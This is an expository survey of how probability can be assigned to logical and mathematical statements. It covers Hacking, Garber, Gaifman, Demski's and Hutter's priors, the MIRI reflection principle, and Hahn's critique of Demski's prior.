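A Dutch book must lose in every possible state of the world, and Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) takes "possible" to mean possible for the person betting. A state is personally possible for you if nothing you have seen or worked out so far rules it out. Before you calculate the digit, states in which it is 7 and states in which it is 3 are all personally possible. A price of 0.10 loses money in some of them and makes money in others, so it is coherent.

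This version of coherence still rules out some assignments. Suppose a child has not worked out that 91 is 7 × 13, and gives "91 is prime" probability 0.6 and "91 is a multiple of 7" probability 0.5. The child does know that a prime larger than 7 cannot be a multiple of 7. A bookmaker who knows no more than that can sell the child a ticket on each sentence, paying 1 if it is true, for a total of 1.10 and pay out at most 1. The two probabilities therefore violate Hacking's rule, though 0.6 and 0.3 would satisfy it. Once the child does the division, every state in which 91 is prime is ruled out.

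Learning by calculation then works in the same way as learning by observation, since both eliminate states. James Joyce's 1998 argument needs the same adjustment as the betting argument. Joyce showed that, for any incoherent probabilities, some coherent ones are closer to the truth in every possible state. If only logically possible states count, one of the extreme values, 0 or 1, is closer to the truth in every state than a probability of 0.1 for the digit. If personally possible states count, neither extreme is closer in every state.

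Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Hacking's proposal also permits too much. It excuses a person from respecting an implication until they have proved it, but leaves open which probabilities to assign in the meantime. The child could give "91 is prime" probability 0.01 or 0.99 and remain coherent, provided the related probabilities fit. It is also unclear what counts as "worked out". Someone who accepts the axioms of PA and can apply the rules of proof has, in one sense, everything needed to reach every theorem. Hacking insisted that having the premises and the rule is not yet knowing the conclusion. That is surely right about people, but it makes coherence depend on psychological facts about which steps a person has taken. Garber disliked bringing knowledge into the framework for this reason. The later reply is that the framework needs only the set of states still open to the person,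 just as ordinary Bayesian accounts take evidence as given without explaining how anybody came to see it.

### Evidence that everybody already had

Clark Glymour's book *Theory and Evidence* (1980) gave a reason to doubt that logical omniscience is a harmless idealisation in empirical science. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers had known this for more than fifty years when Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation in 1915 by showing that it accounted for the extra shift.

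On the usual Bayesian account, E confirms H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H). But if scientists are already certain of E, then P(E) = 1. "H and E" is then exactly as probable as H, so P(H given E) = P(H). On this account, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit would not have confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity, because astronomers already knew about it.

Part of this problem is easy to solve. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), separates evidence learned after a hypothesis H was formulated from evidence known before. If the evidence was learned later, it raised the probability of H at that time, and calling it evidence now means that it did so. On this account, whether E counts as evidence for H can depend on the order in which things were learned. Suppose H has probability 0.5 at first, 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F, and 0.8 given both. Learning E first raises the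 probability of H from 0.5 to 0.7, but learning E after F lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8.

| Order of discovery | After the first | After the second | Effect of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, then F | 0.7 | 0.8 | Raises H by 0.2 |
| F, then E | 0.9 | 0.8 | Lowers H by 0.1 |

Brian Skyrms suggested a repair to Eells that ignores the order. It compares the probability of H given all the evidence with its probability given everything except E. These are 0.8 and 0.9, so E counts against H whichever came first. This looks like the better account of "evidence", since two people who know the same facts and started from the same probabilities ought to agree about which of those facts support a hypothesis.

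None of this helps with Einstein, who knew the evidence before he had the theory. If he had built the theory to produce the 43 arcseconds, there would be nothing to explain, because he would have taken the agreement into account when he first gave the theory a probability. Garber argued that the puzzling cases are those in which a scientist proposes H for other reasons and then discovers that H entails E. This logical discovery raises the scientist's confidence, but a logically omniscient scientist could not make it, because they would have seen the entailment at once.

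### Learning that H entails E

Garber therefore wanted a way to learn "H entails E" by the ordinary Bayesian rule, which replaces P(H) with the probability of H given what one has learned. The rule works only if "H entails E" can start with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. To allow this, Garber set aside Carnap's ideal of something like a scientific robot, with one language for all of science. He compared Bayesian methods instead to a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. The calculator treats each sentence as an atom, with no internal structure, and "H entails E" can be one of these atoms. The possible states are then all the ways of marking the atoms true or false, including some that mark "H entails E" false even though H does entail E.

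Garber adds one condition so that the atom behaves somewhat like entailment: "H, and H entails E" must be exactly as probable as "H, and H entails E, and E". In his numerical example E is certain, and the remaining probability is spread like this:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of H starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist learns that H entails E, only the first column remains, and the probability of H rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proved that, apart from a few degenerate cases, such an arrangement exists for any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 that the scientist gives to H and to the entailment.

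It is just as easy to choose probabilities for which discovering the entailment lowers the probability of H. Suppose the scientist gives 0.1 to H being true with the entailment holding, 0.3 to H being true without it, and 0.3 to each of the two cases in which H is false. H again starts at 0.4, but the discovery lowers it to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The discovery raises the probability of H only if the scientist thinks the entailment more likely when H is true than when H is false. Garber admitted that he could not describe, in any illuminating way, when that is reasonable. Eells thought Garber's general strategy sound but objected that he offers little argument for this step.

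Richard Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, a companion paper to Garber's, concentrates on this step. Before doing the calculation, Einstein could distinguish three cases: his theory entails the observed shift, it entails some other shift, or it entails nothing definite. In the second case the theory is false, since astronomers knew the true shift. Jeffrey assumes that learning only that the theory entails *some* definite shift would not lower its probability.

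Suppose the three cases have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the theory has probability 0.4, both overall and given that one of the first two cases holds. The probability that the theory is true and one of those two cases holds is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. All of this probability falls in the first case, because the theory cannot be true in the second. Learning that the first case holds therefore raises the theory's probability from 0.4 to 0.24/0.3 = 0.8. The theory's probability rises whenever Jeffrey's assumption holds and the second case had some chance of being true.

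Someone could reject the assumption, since a theory that entails nothing about Mercury can't be wrong about it, and learning that the theory does entail something might reasonably lower its probability. But the assumption is mild for a general theory of gravitation. Einstein already expected his theory to apply to planets, so learning that it gave a definite answer about one would hardly have lowered his confidence in it. In discussion after Garber presented the paper, Glymour suggested that the historical facts about Einstein fit Garber's analysis.

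Glymour had another objection, which none of this resolves. He agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but thought the interesting question was which connections count. Garber's calculator can't settle that question, because the meaning of "entails" is not part of it. Garber himself noted that his condition would still hold if the atom for "H entails E" meant simply "H and E".

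Garber's scientist also has to know a great deal of logic. The calculator gives every tautology in its language probability 1, and a truth table for 300 atomic sentences has 2<sup>300</sup> rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quick general method for recognising tautologies exists only if P equals NP. But the calculator constrains beliefs about the digit of π too little. "The digit is 7" would be an atomic sentence with no connection to arithmetic, so any probability for it would be coherent.

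### Coherence within a budget

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), published forty years after his paper on measures, Haim Gaifman keeps the internal structure of arithmetical sentences and limits the reasoner's deductions instead. The reasoner works with a restricted set of sentences, and coherence applies only to the implications that can be inferred within that set. Logical omniscience becomes a matter of degree, because a reasoner with a larger set and longer proofs must respect more implications. Standard coherence is the limiting case with no restriction.

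Probabilities that are coherent over a limited set of sentences can become incoherent when the set grows. A child whose set contains "91 is prime", but no products, may give that sentence probability 0.6. If the set then takes in "7 × 13 = 91" and the rules of multiplication, no coherent assignment over the larger set can keep the 0.6. The child cannot reach the new value by conditioning either, because "7 × 13 = 91" had no probability before. Probabilities of this kind are therefore relative to a set of sentences, and changing the set can force the reasoner to start again.

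Neither Gaifman's restriction nor Hacking's singles out one assignment, but for some sentences frequencies can determine a probability. An odd number N near 10<sup>100</sup> is prime with probability about 1/115 before any further tests. A standard primality test, due to Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, does a short calculation with N and a randomly chosen number. Every prime passes, and an odd composite number passes with probability at most 1/4.

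The odds that N is prime start at 1 to 114. If N passes ten independent rounds, they are multiplied by at least 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, and become at least 9,198 to 1, a probability above 0.9998. This is an ordinary Bayesian calculation about a sentence that PA already settles. People rely on such tests when they generate cryptographic keys.

The weak point is the starting value, which assumes that N is a typical odd number of its size. If N comes from a list of numbers that mathematicians have found interesting, the proportion of primes may be far higher. Every number belongs to many such groups, and choosing among them raises the old difficulty with indifference, where a tenth tail after nine in a row had probability 1/2 or 10/11 depending on which possibilities were treated as equally likely. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the requirement that probabilities match the frequency of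 truth among similar claims back to Savage, and describe it as hard to state formally. For P versus NP, it is hard to say even roughly which claims are similar.

### Equivalent sentences, different numbers

All of these proposals let some logically equivalent sentences have different probabilities. Jaakko Hintikka developed a way of listing logical possibilities that makes such differences systematic. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) uses it to represent the beliefs of a machine that searches for proofs.

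The method sorts worlds by the kinds of individual they contain, and the descriptions become finer as sentences nest more quantifiers. In a language whose only relation is "less than", one quantifier lets us describe an individual *x* only by whether it is less than itself. That makes two kinds of individual and four kinds of world, since each kind may exist or not. With two nested quantifiers, we can also describe *x* by which other individuals exist in relation to it. A second individual *y* can differ in whether *x* < *y*, whether *y* < *x* and whether *y* < *y*, so there are 8 kinds of *y*. There are then 2 × 2<sup>8</sup> = 512 possible descriptions of *x*, and 2<sup>512</sup> kinds of world, or about 10<sup>154</sup>.

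A sentence with two nested quantifiers, such as "everything has something less than it", is true in some of these worlds, and its probability is their total weight. Many of the descriptions are contradictory. In one, some individual has something less than it, but no individual is less than anything. That contradiction is obvious, but others show up only when we add a third or a tenth quantifier. A program that searches through proofs eventually finds every contradictory description, but no program can confirm every consistent one, so none can decide in general whether a description is contradictory. Until a reasoner has ruled out a contradictory description, it gives that description some weight.

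Suppose S is a theorem of logic, but a reasoner gives weight 0.2 to contradictory worlds in which S is false. S then has probability 0.8, while the equivalent sentence "S or not S" has probability 1. If the reasoner later splits those worlds into finer ones and finds that none is consistent, it moves their weight elsewhere, and the probability of S rises to 1. Huang points out that a system for finding proofs must be able to give equivalent sentences different probabilities, because always giving them equal probabilities would already require a machine that could find the proofs.

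Huang requires only that a reasonable reasoner never give a possibility weight 0 before refuting it. To set the weights, he proposes a game in which two players take turns contesting whether a description is consistent. A machine could learn by playing against itself, as programs have learned Go, and good weights would be those that lead to proofs. Unlike Carnap's and Gaifman's answers, this one makes the weights depend on success at a task. Huang treats the scheme as a thought experiment because the list of worlds grows so fast with the number of nested quantifiers. Grouping possibilities more coarsely would shorten the list, but the machine would then miss some proofs.

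### Is it a new kind of uncertainty?

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane doubt that any of this requires a new kind of uncertainty. In their view, a person who gives the digit probability 1/10 is incoherent in de Finetti's ordinary sense, and theorists should measure how incoherent the person is. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they offer such a measure, which they first proposed in 1999, as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

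They contrast it with two other strategies. One relaxes the rules about which collections of sentences need probabilities, as Garber and Gaifman do. In the other, Good imagines a statistician whose assistant withholds some of the data. If the assistant reports only "it is a digit, and the ten digits turn up equally often", then the ordinary rules give each digit a probability of 1/10. But a person betting on a digit of π is both statistician and assistant, and has to ignore information they already have, which violates the principle that a reasoner should use all its evidence.

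In one version of the measure, the rate of incoherence is the largest sure loss a bookmaker could impose per unit of face value on the tickets. Someone who prices A and not-A at 0.60 each loses 0.20 on tickets with a total face value of 2, a rate of 0.10. At 0.51 each, the rate falls to 0.01. The rate therefore distinguishes degrees of incoherence, and a reasoner can lower it by calculating.

The measure is less helpful as advice about what to believe before calculating. A price of 0.10 has a rate of 0.10 if the digit is not 7 and 0.90 if it is, and only someone who knows the digit can tell which rate applies. Suppose the bettor averages over the two cases, with a chance of 1/10 that the digit is 7. A price of 0.10 then has an average rate of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18, while a price of 0 has an average rate of 0.10. Minimising the expected rate on this single ticket would thus lead the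 bettor to be certain that the digit is not 7 without calculating it.

Another option is to restrict the bookmaker and leave the bettor unchanged. MacFie considers arbitrage by traders with limited computing power, and the weakened Dutch book test of logical induction also limits what the opponent can compute. The limit must be set carefully, because an ordinary laptop finds the 87,653rd digit of π in well under a second, so a price of 0.10 is safe only for digits much further out.

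## How did the priors over whole theories of 2012 and 2013 work?

Limiting the reasoner or the bookmaker does not determine which probabilities to start from. Three papers from 2012 and 2013 set aside limits on thinking time and looked for good starting probabilities over a whole language, including the language of arithmetic. One, by Abram Demski, adapts Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for predicting sequences of symbols.

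### Solomonoff's weighted programs

Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs, written as strings of 0s and 1s. Take a universal machine U, which can imitate any other computer, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program p, with |p| bits, is 2<sup>−|p|</sup>. The probability that U's output starts with a string x is therefore

M(x) = the sum of 2<sup>−|p|</sup> over all programs p whose output starts with x.

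The sum includes each program only up to the last bit U has read when it finishes printing x. Otherwise, a program and its longer continuations would both count. Leonid Levin later fixed a flaw in Solomonoff's own definition, according to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*.

The probability that y comes after x is M(xy)/M(x). Suppose, to simplify, that only two programs fit the data 010101. One is 10 bits long and outputs 0 next, and the other is 13 bits long and outputs 1 next. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9.

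M's main attraction is a theorem in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. If some other computable method of prediction can be described in 100 bits, M gives every string, however long, at least 2<sup>−100</sup> times the probability that the other method gives it. Changing the universal machine also changes M's probabilities by at most a fixed factor, since each such machine can simulate the others. Solomonoff's prior still depends on a language, as Carnap's did, but enough data will outweigh the difference between languages.

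A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2<sup>−|p|</sup> whenever one finishes printing x. The total never falls, but a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x, so nobody can tell how far the total is below M(x).

An argument like Putnam's shows that no method can calculate M, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of it. If a program could calculate M, a second program could build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that M gives probability at most 0.6. M would then give the first n symbols probability at most 0.6<sup>n</sup>. But this second program has a fixed length L, so M gives the first n symbols probability at least 2<sup>−L</sup> for every n. If L is 1,000, the bounds contradict each other by the 1,400th symbol.

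M is also not a full probability assignment. Some programs print x and then stop, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Rescaling them fixes this, and the result is still limit-computable. Removing every program that stops printing would also fix it, but we can't tell from a finite run that a program will print for ever, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the resulting prior is not even limit-computable.

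### Demski's random theories

An obvious way to apply M to logic is to number all the sentences and let the nth symbol be 1 if sentence n is true. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, gives two reasons why this fails. M has no rule linking a sentence's symbol to its negation's, so someone who accepts A would still give not-A some probability. The programs behind M also print their symbols in order, whereas a program that searches for proofs finds theorems in whatever order they turn up. Demski considered programs that print pairs of positions and symbols in any order, but chose to build theories directly out of random sentences:

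1. Generate a random sentence, choosing each symbol with a fixed probability, so that longer sentences tend to be much less likely. Each digit of a numbered symbol's subscript has probability 1/11, and so does ending the subscript, so the subscript 25 costs a factor of 1/11<sup>3</sup> = 1/1,331.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat for ever. P(A) is the probability that A ends up among the kept sentences.

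In a toy version, the generator produces only four sentences: "*a* is lit" with probability 4/9, its negation with probability 2/9, "everything is lit" with probability 2/9, and its negation with probability 1/9.

| First sentence | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| *a* is lit | 4/9 | "Everything is lit" joins with probability 2/3, its negation with probability 1/3 |
| *a* is not lit | 2/9 | Only "not everything is lit" can join |
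| Everything is lit | 2/9 | Only "*a* is lit" can join |
| Not everything is lit | 1/9 | "*a* is lit" joins with probability 2/3, its negation with probability 1/3 |

The probability of "*a* is lit" is 4/9 + 2/9 + (1/9 × 2/3) = 20/27, or 0.74. The probability of "everything is lit" is (4/9 × 2/3) + 2/9 = 14/27, or 0.52. The generator is twice as likely to produce each sentence as its negation, so without the consistency check both would have probability 2/3. Because "everything is lit" implies "*a* is lit", the check raises the probability of "*a* is lit" and lowers that of "everything is lit".

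The full version is coherent for similar reasons. At every stage, at least one of A and not-A is consistent with the kept sentences, and that sentence has the same positive chance of being drawn each time. So with probability 1, one of them eventually joins the kept sentences, and the other never can. A provable sentence never conflicts with the kept sentences, so it also joins with probability 1. If A and B exclude each other, "A or B" joins exactly when one of them does, because if neither joins, their negations do, and these rule out "A or B". So P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

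Every consistent sentence has a positive probability, because it may be the first one drawn. The same is true of many theories with infinitely many axioms, including PA. No consistent sentence in PA's own language implies all of PA's axioms, but Demski's language has an unlimited supply of spare symbols. If we use one of them to mean "number *x* belongs to set *y*", a single induction axiom about sets can replace the infinitely many axioms about formulas, and a few further axioms specify which sets exist. Together these axioms form one consistent sentence that implies PA. Once the process draws it, every theorem of PA eventually joins the theory. Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this result in 1952, and William Craig and Robert Vaught extended it in 1958. Their work implies that every consistent theory has a positive probability if it uses only finitely many symbols and a program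 can list its axioms.

This also shows that no program can calculate Demski's prior. Let K be the long sentence that implies PA. If a program could calculate P, it could also calculate P(A and K)/P(K) for every sentence A. Those values would be a coherent assignment over PA, and no such assignment is computable.

A program can nevertheless approximate the prior by simulating the process repeatedly. In its tth run, it draws sentences one at a time, searches for a contradiction for t steps after each draw, and drops the new sentence if it finds one. Once it has accepted A or not-A, it records which and starts the next run. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so later runs miss fewer of them, and the share of runs that accept A approaches P(A). Demski's printed program mistakenly ends a run when it draws A even if it has just rejected A, but this is easy to correct.

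The approximation also roughly describes a reasoner who has not finished thinking. If a statement's proof is too long to find in the available time, the program treats the statement like an unprovable one and assesses it by how well it fits the evidence. Demski suggested that the probability of an unproved general claim would then tend to rise as its instances turned out to be true, but he could not make this precise.

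Even the exact prior does not let instances settle a general claim, because it gives a positive probability to the theory that every named thing is F but something without a name is not. As with the unnamed dark lamp, no inspection of named cases can rule this theory out, so the probability of "everything is F" levels off below 1. Demski thought this appropriate to the semantics of first-order logic but undesirable elsewhere. (The prior has a separate weakness with frequencies.)

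### A prior that can confirm every law

Hutter and colleagues presented their work at a workshop in New York in 2011 and published it in a journal in 2013. They asked what probability to give a new sentence when some others already have probabilities. The answer had to agree with the given probabilities and reduce to ordinary deduction when they were all 0 or 1. It also had to allow learning from experience, including the confirmation of general laws, up to near-certainty about a law whose instances keep coming out true.

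The last requirement needs the Gaifman condition, which rules out full non-dogmatism because it forces unnamed exceptions to have probability 0. The weaker version of non-dogmatism is called the Cournot condition, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose principle was that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. A prior meets this condition if it gives a positive probability to every sentence that is true in some separating model. A model is separating if, for any two different properties in it, some named thing has one and lacks the other. For example, if "is lit" and "is a lamp" are different properties in a separating model, then some named thing is either lit but not a lamp, or a lamp but not lit.

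The construction that meets both conditions is short:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one separating model.
2. For the ith sentence on the list, choose one separating model in which it is true, and give that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)).
3. Let P(A) be the total weight of the chosen models in which A is true.

The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. The first n add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), so all of them together sum to 1. The ith sentence has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)), which satisfies the Cournot condition. The Gaifman condition also holds, because each chosen model satisfies it and so does any weighted average of them.

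Suppose we number the ravens, and the models in which the law "all ravens are black" is true have a total weight of 0.05. Models in which the first 100 ravens are black but some later one is not have a total weight of 0.01. After 100 black ravens, the law has probability 0.05/0.06 = 0.83. Further black ravens rule out models of the second kind, and once the remaining ones have a total weight of only 0.001, the law has probability 0.05/0.051 = 0.98. In Demski's prior, some of the competing weight belongs to models in which the non-black raven has no number, and no observation can remove that weight.

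Hutter and colleagues prove that, in a countable language, a prior's probability for every law that has a separating model can approach 1 as instances are observed if and only if the prior meets both the Gaifman and the Cournot conditions. If all patterns of black and non-black ravens get equal weight, observed ravens never change the probabilities for unobserved ones, and the probability that a non-black raven exists is 1. They conclude that probabilities for individual ravens should come from a prior that already gives weight to general sentences, even if the only question is the colour of the next raven. They found no simple rule for setting the weights raven by raven that would confirm every law.

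The result depends on the language. If we add an operator for "the thing such that …", then "the raven that is not black" can name an exception that no ordinary number refers to. The Gaifman condition then has to cover that name too, so observing every numbered raven is no longer enough to confirm the law. The paper offers no way to keep the operator without this problem, so it leaves the operator out of its logic.

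They also explain how to combine the prior with uncertain knowledge. If we are certain of some axioms, we condition on them. If we are only partly sure of something, we change the prior as little as possible, measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the prior gives wind probability 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't, and we want rain to have probability 0.6. The smallest change keeps both conditional probabilities the same, so the probability of wind becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

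The construction is valuable mainly because it proves that suitable priors exist. The probabilities it assigns depend on the order of the list and on the model chosen for each sentence, and neither choice has any particular justification. No program can carry out the construction, because no program can decide in general which sentences belong on the list. For an agent that accepts PA, the Gaifman condition also forces the prior to give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. The paper calls its example of a reasoning agent "fictitious" for this reason and leaves its approximation as an open problem. Of the two priors, a program can approach only Demski's, which gives up the Gaifman condition.

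### Probabilities for statements about probabilities

Neither prior handles sentences about its own values in any special way. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, discusses such sentences. Tarski's theorem shows that a language as expressive as arithmetic cannot define its own truth. An excerpt from their draft, in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), argues that such a language can still have a symbol for its own probability function.

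The work came out of a MIRI workshop on self-modifying AI. According to Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, so an AI that required such a proof before rewriting itself would seem to have to accept a mathematically weaker successor each time. Having the AI assign probabilities to claims about its own reasoning looked like a possible solution.

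Adding a symbol P to the language of a theory T makes "P(A) is less than 0.3" a sentence. Ideally, the new symbol would describe the actual probabilities exactly, so that P(A) would lie strictly between two fractions *a* and *b* if and only if the sentence "*a* < P(A) < *b*" had probability 1. But no coherent assignment can satisfy this rule. Gödel's method gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the rule gives "P(G) is less than 1" probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then "P(G) is less than 1" also has probability 1, so the rule makes it true, which is again a contradiction.

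The authors kept one direction of the rule:

If *a* < P(A) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(A) < *b*") = 1, for all fractions *a* and *b*.

This is the reflection principle. It applies to every sentence A, including those that contain the symbol P. It also implies a partial converse, that if the sentence "P(A) is at least *a* and at most *b*" has positive probability, it is true. If it were false, P(A) would lie in some open interval that does not overlap the range from *a* to *b*. The claim that P(A) lies in that interval would then have probability 1, so the original sentence would have probability 0.

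Yudkowsky's example is a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) is less than 0.3". If P(H) were below 0.3, the principle would give H probability 1, and if it were above 0.3, the principle would give H probability 0. So P(H) is exactly 0.3. The principle then gives probability 1 to "P(H) is between 0.29 and 0.31" and to the same claim for any narrower interval around 0.3, but it does not determine whether P(H) is below 0.3. That claim is equivalent to H, so it has probability 0.3, and its negation has probability 0.7. The paradox disappears because the assignment does not give probability 1 to any exact value of P(H).

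### Finding the fixed point

It remains to show that some assignment satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the proof:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments over the extended language that give T probability 1.
2. For any assignment Q in this set, collect all the true statements of the form "*a* < Q(A) < *b*", and write each with the symbol P in place of Q.
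3. Let f(Q) be the set of all assignments that give every collected statement probability 1. An assignment obeys the reflection principle exactly when it belongs to its own f(Q).

For the sentence H alone, we can draw f as a graph. If Q(H) is below 0.3, every assignment in f(Q) gives H probability 1, and if Q(H) is above 0.3, every assignment gives it probability 0. If Q(H) is exactly 0.3, assignments in f(Q) can give H any probability from 0 to 1. The graph therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.3 and continues along the bottom. The diagonal line where output equals input crosses it at 0.3. Under the exact rule, the vertical part would be missing, and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

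Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to infinitely many sentences. The set of assignments has to be compact and convex, which it is, since any average of coherent assignments is also coherent. Each f(Q) has to be convex and contain at least one assignment. Interpreting the symbol P as Q in any model of T gives one. The graph of f also has to be closed, meaning that it contains all limits of its points. It is closed because the intervals are open. If Q(A) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then so do the values that all assignments close enough to Q give to A, so the statement keeps its probability of 1 in the limit. If the intervals included their endpoints, a sequence of values could approach an endpoint from outside, and the limit could break the rule.

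The theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists but gives no way to calculate it, as Yudkowsky acknowledged at the time. It also does not single out one of the assignments that satisfy the principle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to prove that reflective oracles exist. Reflective oracles answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and they also leave the answer open exactly at the borderline value.

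### The price of the small error

The principle has a drawback, which appears with the sentence G from the failed exact rule. G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the principle would give G probability 1, so P(G) must be 1. The principle then also gives probability 1 to "P(G) is greater than 0.9", "P(G) is greater than 0.99" and so on. A complete theory drawn at random in the way that coherent assignments allow therefore contains, with probability 1, all of these sentences and also G. In the models of such a theory, P(G) is below 1 but above every ordinary fraction below 1, so it is not an ordinary number.

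By this argument, *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment over PA that obeys the principle gives probability 0 to the theories in which P behaves like an ordinary function on ordinary numbers. So these assignments also break the Gaifman condition, because they give probability 1 to "For some number *n*, P(G) is less than 1 − 1/*n*" but probability 0 to each instance of it. The same post shows that a measure on the ordinary theories can satisfy a version of the principle if it only has to be finitely additive. This is a limited improvement, since it removes the infinitesimals by giving up the link between the probability of an infinite sequence of claims and the probabilities of its finite parts.

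Such a reasoner is also limited in what it can believe about itself. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that even a modest set of axioms for probability becomes inconsistent if we add the rule that whenever a sentence has probability 1, the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The 2013 paper had already noted that an assignment which obeys the reflection principle cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the principle.

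The later post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result. It shows that P must assign probability 0 to the sentence R, which states inside the theory that P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. Suppose that P(R) is 0.01. The earlier argument for P(G) = 1 can be carried out inside the theory, so R implies that P(G) = 1, and hence that G is false. Not-G therefore has probability at least 0.01, and P(G) is at most 0.99. The reflection principle then gives probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. The same argument rules out any other positive value of P(R).

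The post's author had worked on this with Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher. They had hoped to start with a system that gave its own reflection principle a small positive probability and then strengthen the system by repeatedly conditioning on that principle. An initial probability of 0 rules this out, though a weaker version of the inner principle might still be possible.

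## What was wrong with those priors, and what replaced them?

A program can approach Demski's prior, but the prior handles statistics badly. Paul Christiano pointed this out at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, and Hahn wrote up an example almost immediately in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*.

### Nine cases in ten

Suppose φ is a new predicate that no axiom mentions, so that φ(1), φ(2), φ(3), ... are logically independent. Demski's process adds random sentences unless they contradict earlier ones. It is as likely to draw φ(n) as its negation, so each φ(n) starts with probability 1/2. If we then learn that exactly 90% of the sentences from φ(1) to φ(10<sup>100</sup>) are true, with no other information, we would expect each of them to have probability 0.9.

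In a version with ten cases, exactly nine of them true, the first case that the process draws is true with probability 1/2, because neither answer contradicts the information. If that case is false, the other nine must be true. If it is true, the next case is again a fair coin toss. In the order they are drawn, the cases therefore have probabilities 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on up to 0.998 of being true. These average exactly 0.9, but the early ones are far too low and the late ones too high.

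In the full example, at most 10<sup>99</sup> cases can be false. Fair coin tosses reach this limit after about 2 × 10<sup>99</sup> cases, and the remaining 8 × 10<sup>99</sup> must then all be true. This would be harmless if the order were uniformly random, since each case would have probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But in Hahn's version of the process, each extra bit of length halves a sentence's chance of being drawn, so a sentence that is 50 bits shorter is about 10<sup>15</sup> times as likely to be drawn at any step. The process therefore settles the short sentence φ(7) early, with a coin toss, and its probability stays at about 0.5.

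The same goes for huge numbers that have short descriptions, such as the number formed by the last hundred digits of ⌊πT⌋, where T is a tower of 7s. Nothing connects that number to φ, but the prior makes it five times as likely as an average case to be an exception.

A reasonable objection to this calculation is that it treats the 90% statement as an axiom. Bayesian updating would instead run the process without the statement and then discard every run in which the statement came out false. If the process drew only cases of φ and their negations, all patterns of true and false would start out equally probable, and each case would have probability exactly 0.9 once those runs were discarded.

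However, the process can also draw the 90% statement itself. The chance that 10<sup>100</sup> fair coins land exactly 90% heads is about 1 in 2 to the power 5 × 10<sup>99</sup>, while the chance that a statement of 1,000 bits comes up early is very roughly 1 in 2<sup>1,000</sup>. Nearly all the surviving runs will therefore have drawn the statement, or something that implies it, near the start. Runs that drew only the statement still settle the short cases by coin tosses. Others drew a rule such as "φ holds for every number that is not a multiple of 10", which makes nine in ten cases true. Updating therefore probably softens the failure, leaving simply described cases with probabilities somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

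### Coherence among the sentences in use

The workshop's participants wanted a prior that a program could compute and quickly update. They wanted its values to converge as the reasoner considered more sentences, and every sentence of length ℓ to have probability at least 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> unless coherence forces it to 0. They also wanted the prior to give the right answer in the 90% example. Hahn judged Demski's prior the closest to satisfactory, although it is slow to compute and fails the example.

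Hahn imagines a mathematician with a finite memory whose probabilities have to be coherent only within the set S of sentences the mathematician has in mind, as in Gaifman's 2004 proposal. Equivalent sentences need equal probabilities only if some proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in S. The mathematician can therefore be certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) and still give one of its theorems probability 0.6, as long as every proof of the theorem uses a sentence outside S.

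Many assignments are coherent within S, so the mathematician needs a way to choose one. Christiano suggested the assignment that maximises a quantity like entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread:

the sum, over all sentences A in S, of −μ(A) × P(A) × log P(A), where μ(A) = 2<sup>−length of A</sup>.

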